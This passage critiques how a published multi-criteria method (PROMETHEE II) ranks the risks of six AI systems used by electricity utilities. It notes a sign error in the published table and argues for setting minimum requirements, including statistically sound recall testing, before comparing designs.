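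Heymann and colleagues asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of their six systems, including whether it was a black box, whether it ran automatically and whether a failure could cause widespread harm. They then compared the systems in pairs using a method called PROMETHEE II, partly to keep a good answer to one question from completely offsetting a bad answer to another.

With yes-or-no answers and equal weights, however, the method only counts the risks. For these six systems, the published answers give

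score = 0.629 − 0.171 × number of risks

where a higher score means a safer system. One system judges in real time whether the grid could survive a disturbance. Another estimates how much electricity Swiss consumers have saved. Each has five of the seven risks, so both score −0.229. The grid system could cause widespread harm and the Swiss one could not, but the Swiss system uses private data and the grid system doesn't, so the two differences cancel out.

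The published table also gives the demand forecasting tool a score of −0.286, although its answers work out to +0.286. With the correct sign, it is the second-safest of the six.

Weighting the questions can reduce the problem. Five of the six experts whom Heymann and colleagues interviewed gave widespread harm the highest weight, which would distinguish the two systems. But unless the question about widespread harm outweighs all the others combined, enough good answers to the others can still offset a bad answer to it.

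A safer procedure is to set minimum requirements first and reject any design that fails one of them. For the protection device, these might include a maximum response time, a minimum recall for dangerous faults and a record that identifies the software version after each event. Some minimums come from the law and others from the safety case. Engineers can then compare the remaining designs by likely harm and cost. Transparency beyond the minimum is worth paying for only if someone will use it.

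A test result should exceed the required minimum by enough to allow for sampling error. If the required recall is 90% and a detector finds 92 of 100 test faults, the standard error of the recall estimate is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true recall could easily be below 90%. The utility needs more test cases before it can treat the requirement as met.

When no available design meets every minimum, the utility can give the AI a more limited role, such as advising instead of controlling, or use it only in conditions where it has been shown to meet them.
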